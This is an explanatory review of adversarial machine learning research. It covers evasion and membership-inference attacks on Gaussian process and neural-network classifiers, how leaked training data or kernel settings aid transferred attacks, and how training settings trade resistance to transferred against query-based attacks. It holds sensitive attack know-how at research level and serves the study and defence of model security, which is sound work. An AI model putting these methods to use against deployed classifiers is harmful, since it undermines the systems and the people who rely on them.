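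Grosse and colleagues attribute the attack's success on house numbers to differences between the training and test data. On malware, they suspect sparse features, most of which are zero. When they used a sparse Gaussian process with inducing points, the attack on malware performed near chance, except on PDF files at the short length scale. This is a promising defence, but it doesn't confirm their explanation, because inducing points could hide individual training points whether or not the features are sparse.

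The preprint also claims that an attacker could calculate the training data from enough outputs. The conference version instead says that this is impossible, which overstates the difficulty. Two different sets of Gaussian bumps with the same width can't add up to the same function, so exact outputs at enough inputs would in principle determine every training point with a nonzero weight. But the equations are nonlinear, and small rounding errors could make them very hard to solve in practice, especially when the bumps overlap heavily.

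In neural networks, defending against evasion can make membership inference easier. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) studied this effect in adversarially trained networks. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, suggest that overfitting and memorisation are the underlying causes of such side effects. The TRADES network that Yang and colleagues tested was far more robust on its training images than on new ones, and an attacker could use that gap to recognise training images. Adversarial training tends to make networks smoother, so smoothness alone doesn't protect the training data. *Amulet* (2025) notes that a comprehensive evaluation of the factors behind these interactions is still missing.

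### How much would a leak help a transferred attack?

An attacker who has the training data and the kernel settings can craft white-box attacks on an exact copy of a Gaussian process classifier. Grosse and colleagues mention in their preprint that stealing the model makes evasion easier, but they didn't measure by how much.

If the attacker has the data, an 8% error in the length scale may hardly matter. In the earlier example with three training points and a length scale of 0.5, the boundary is 0.484 from the first point. In a copy with a length scale of 0.54, it is at 0.478. An attack that stopped exactly at the copy's boundary would fall just short of the real one, but a slightly larger change would work.

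Knowing the length scale could even mislead an attacker who lacks the target's training data. Demontis and colleagues found that a smooth surrogate could fool a weakly regularised target far more often than a copy of the target trained on different data could. An attacker who learned that a target had a short length scale might therefore build a worse surrogate by matching it. Matching a long length scale would give a smooth surrogate, but the attacker might have chosen one anyway, so leaking it may do the defender little harm.

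The training data should be more useful to an attacker when the length scale is short, because the target then depends more on individual examples. But membership inference only confirms that the attacker's candidates were in the training set and doesn't produce new ones. In the experiment, the attacker already knew most of what it would have revealed.

Nobody seems to have measured how much either leak helps evasion of Gaussian processes. In *SoK*, Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) surveyed attacks that help other attacks and found no earlier work that used membership inference to improve evasion of any type of model. They expect it to help by making the surrogate more like the target. They tested five other previously untried combinations, but not this one.

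In related work on neural networks, *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) varied how much training data the surrogate and target shared, from none to all, while keeping their architectures the same. More overlap didn't reliably make attacks more successful, and the pattern differed between datasets, so confirming a few more training examples may not always help.

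*Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2017) measured the benefit of knowing a target's architecture family. With 100 queries, a classifier picked the correct family out of five 90% of the time. Attacks crafted on the predicted family caused an error rate of 85.7%, compared with 82.2% for attacks crafted on a mixture of families and 100% for white-box attacks. Knowing the family helped most against ResNet and DenseNet targets. Against SqueezeNet, attacks crafted on the same family did slightly worse than those crafted on the mixture.

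### Transferred attacks against query-based attacks

Zimmer and Karame make a different argument that defences conflict. Their less smooth neural networks resisted transferred attacks better, which they attribute partly to lower gradient alignment. Median alignment fell from about 0.25 at high learning rates to about zero at the lowest. They also claim that smoother networks resist query-based attacks better.

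They support this second claim with a simplified form of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' bound, in which higher curvature shortens the guaranteed distance to a mistake. But the bound applies to any attacker, so it doesn't explain why queries in particular would be less effective.

In the experiments, the query-based attacker used Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that bring the model closer to a mistake. The attacker could make up to 500 queries per image. Both kinds of attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255. The table shows the accuracy of single networks on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10).

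| Training | Clean | Transferred attack | Query-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings (learning rate 0.1) | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| Learning rate 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| Very low weight decay (0.000004) | 87% | 41% | 26% |
| Best joint setting | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| Adversarial training | 86% | 69% | 68% |

Lowering the learning rate helps against transferred attacks but makes query-based attacks more effective. The same happens on ImageNet, where cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under transferred attack from 11% to 20% but lowered it under query-based attack from 34% to 12%. Clean accuracy also fell from 69% to 47%, a loss of 22 points compared with the 9 gained under transferred attack.

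But the conflict can be avoided. Lowering weight decay, a penalty on large weights, improved resistance to transferred attacks with little effect on resistance to query-based ones. To find settings that resisted both, Zimmer and Karame tried 100 combinations of learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size. The best combination for a single network kept a high learning rate, with low weight decay and a large batch size. Its accuracy under query-based attacks was only slightly higher than the default's. That difference could be noise, because the default's accuracy under these attacks ranges from 26% to 34% across four of their tables.

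Combining networks trained on different data also helped against both attacks. With default settings, a group of seven networks, each trained on a separate part of the data, had 86% accuracy on clean inputs, 63% under transferred attack and 41% under query-based attack. Adversarial training worked better against both attacks but took much more computation. It can also make other people's models easier to attack, because *Defense That Attacks* found that adversarially trained networks make better surrogates.

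The query limit makes ordinary networks look more robust than they are. White-box attacks with almost the same budget reduced Yang and colleagues' ordinarily trained network to 0% accuracy, so the 26% accuracy that remained here probably reflects the 500-query limit more than real robustness.

A defence based on unusual training settings also works best if the attacker doesn't know them. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* used queries to predict how digit classifiers had been trained. It guessed the batch size correctly 50% of the time and the optimisation method 72% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. An attacker who worked out the settings could train surrogates the same way.

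### Does the conflict apply to kernel classifiers?

Zimmer and Karame tested only neural networks, and the learning rate has no real equivalent in a Gaussian process classifier. With the kernel settings fixed, the Laplace approximation has a single best solution, so the learning rate could affect how quickly training finds it but not the final decision function. The nearest equivalent to weight decay is regularisation, and in the digit experiments of Demontis and colleagues, strong regularisation made kernel classifiers safer against both white-box and transferred attacks.

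A short length scale could produce a different pattern, in which the classifier appears to resist both transferred and query-based attacks even if evading it requires no larger change to the input. With a short length scale, the score can fall as an input moves away from the boundary, as in the two-point example. A query-based attacker who keeps any small change that lowers the score may therefore move the input farther from the boundary.
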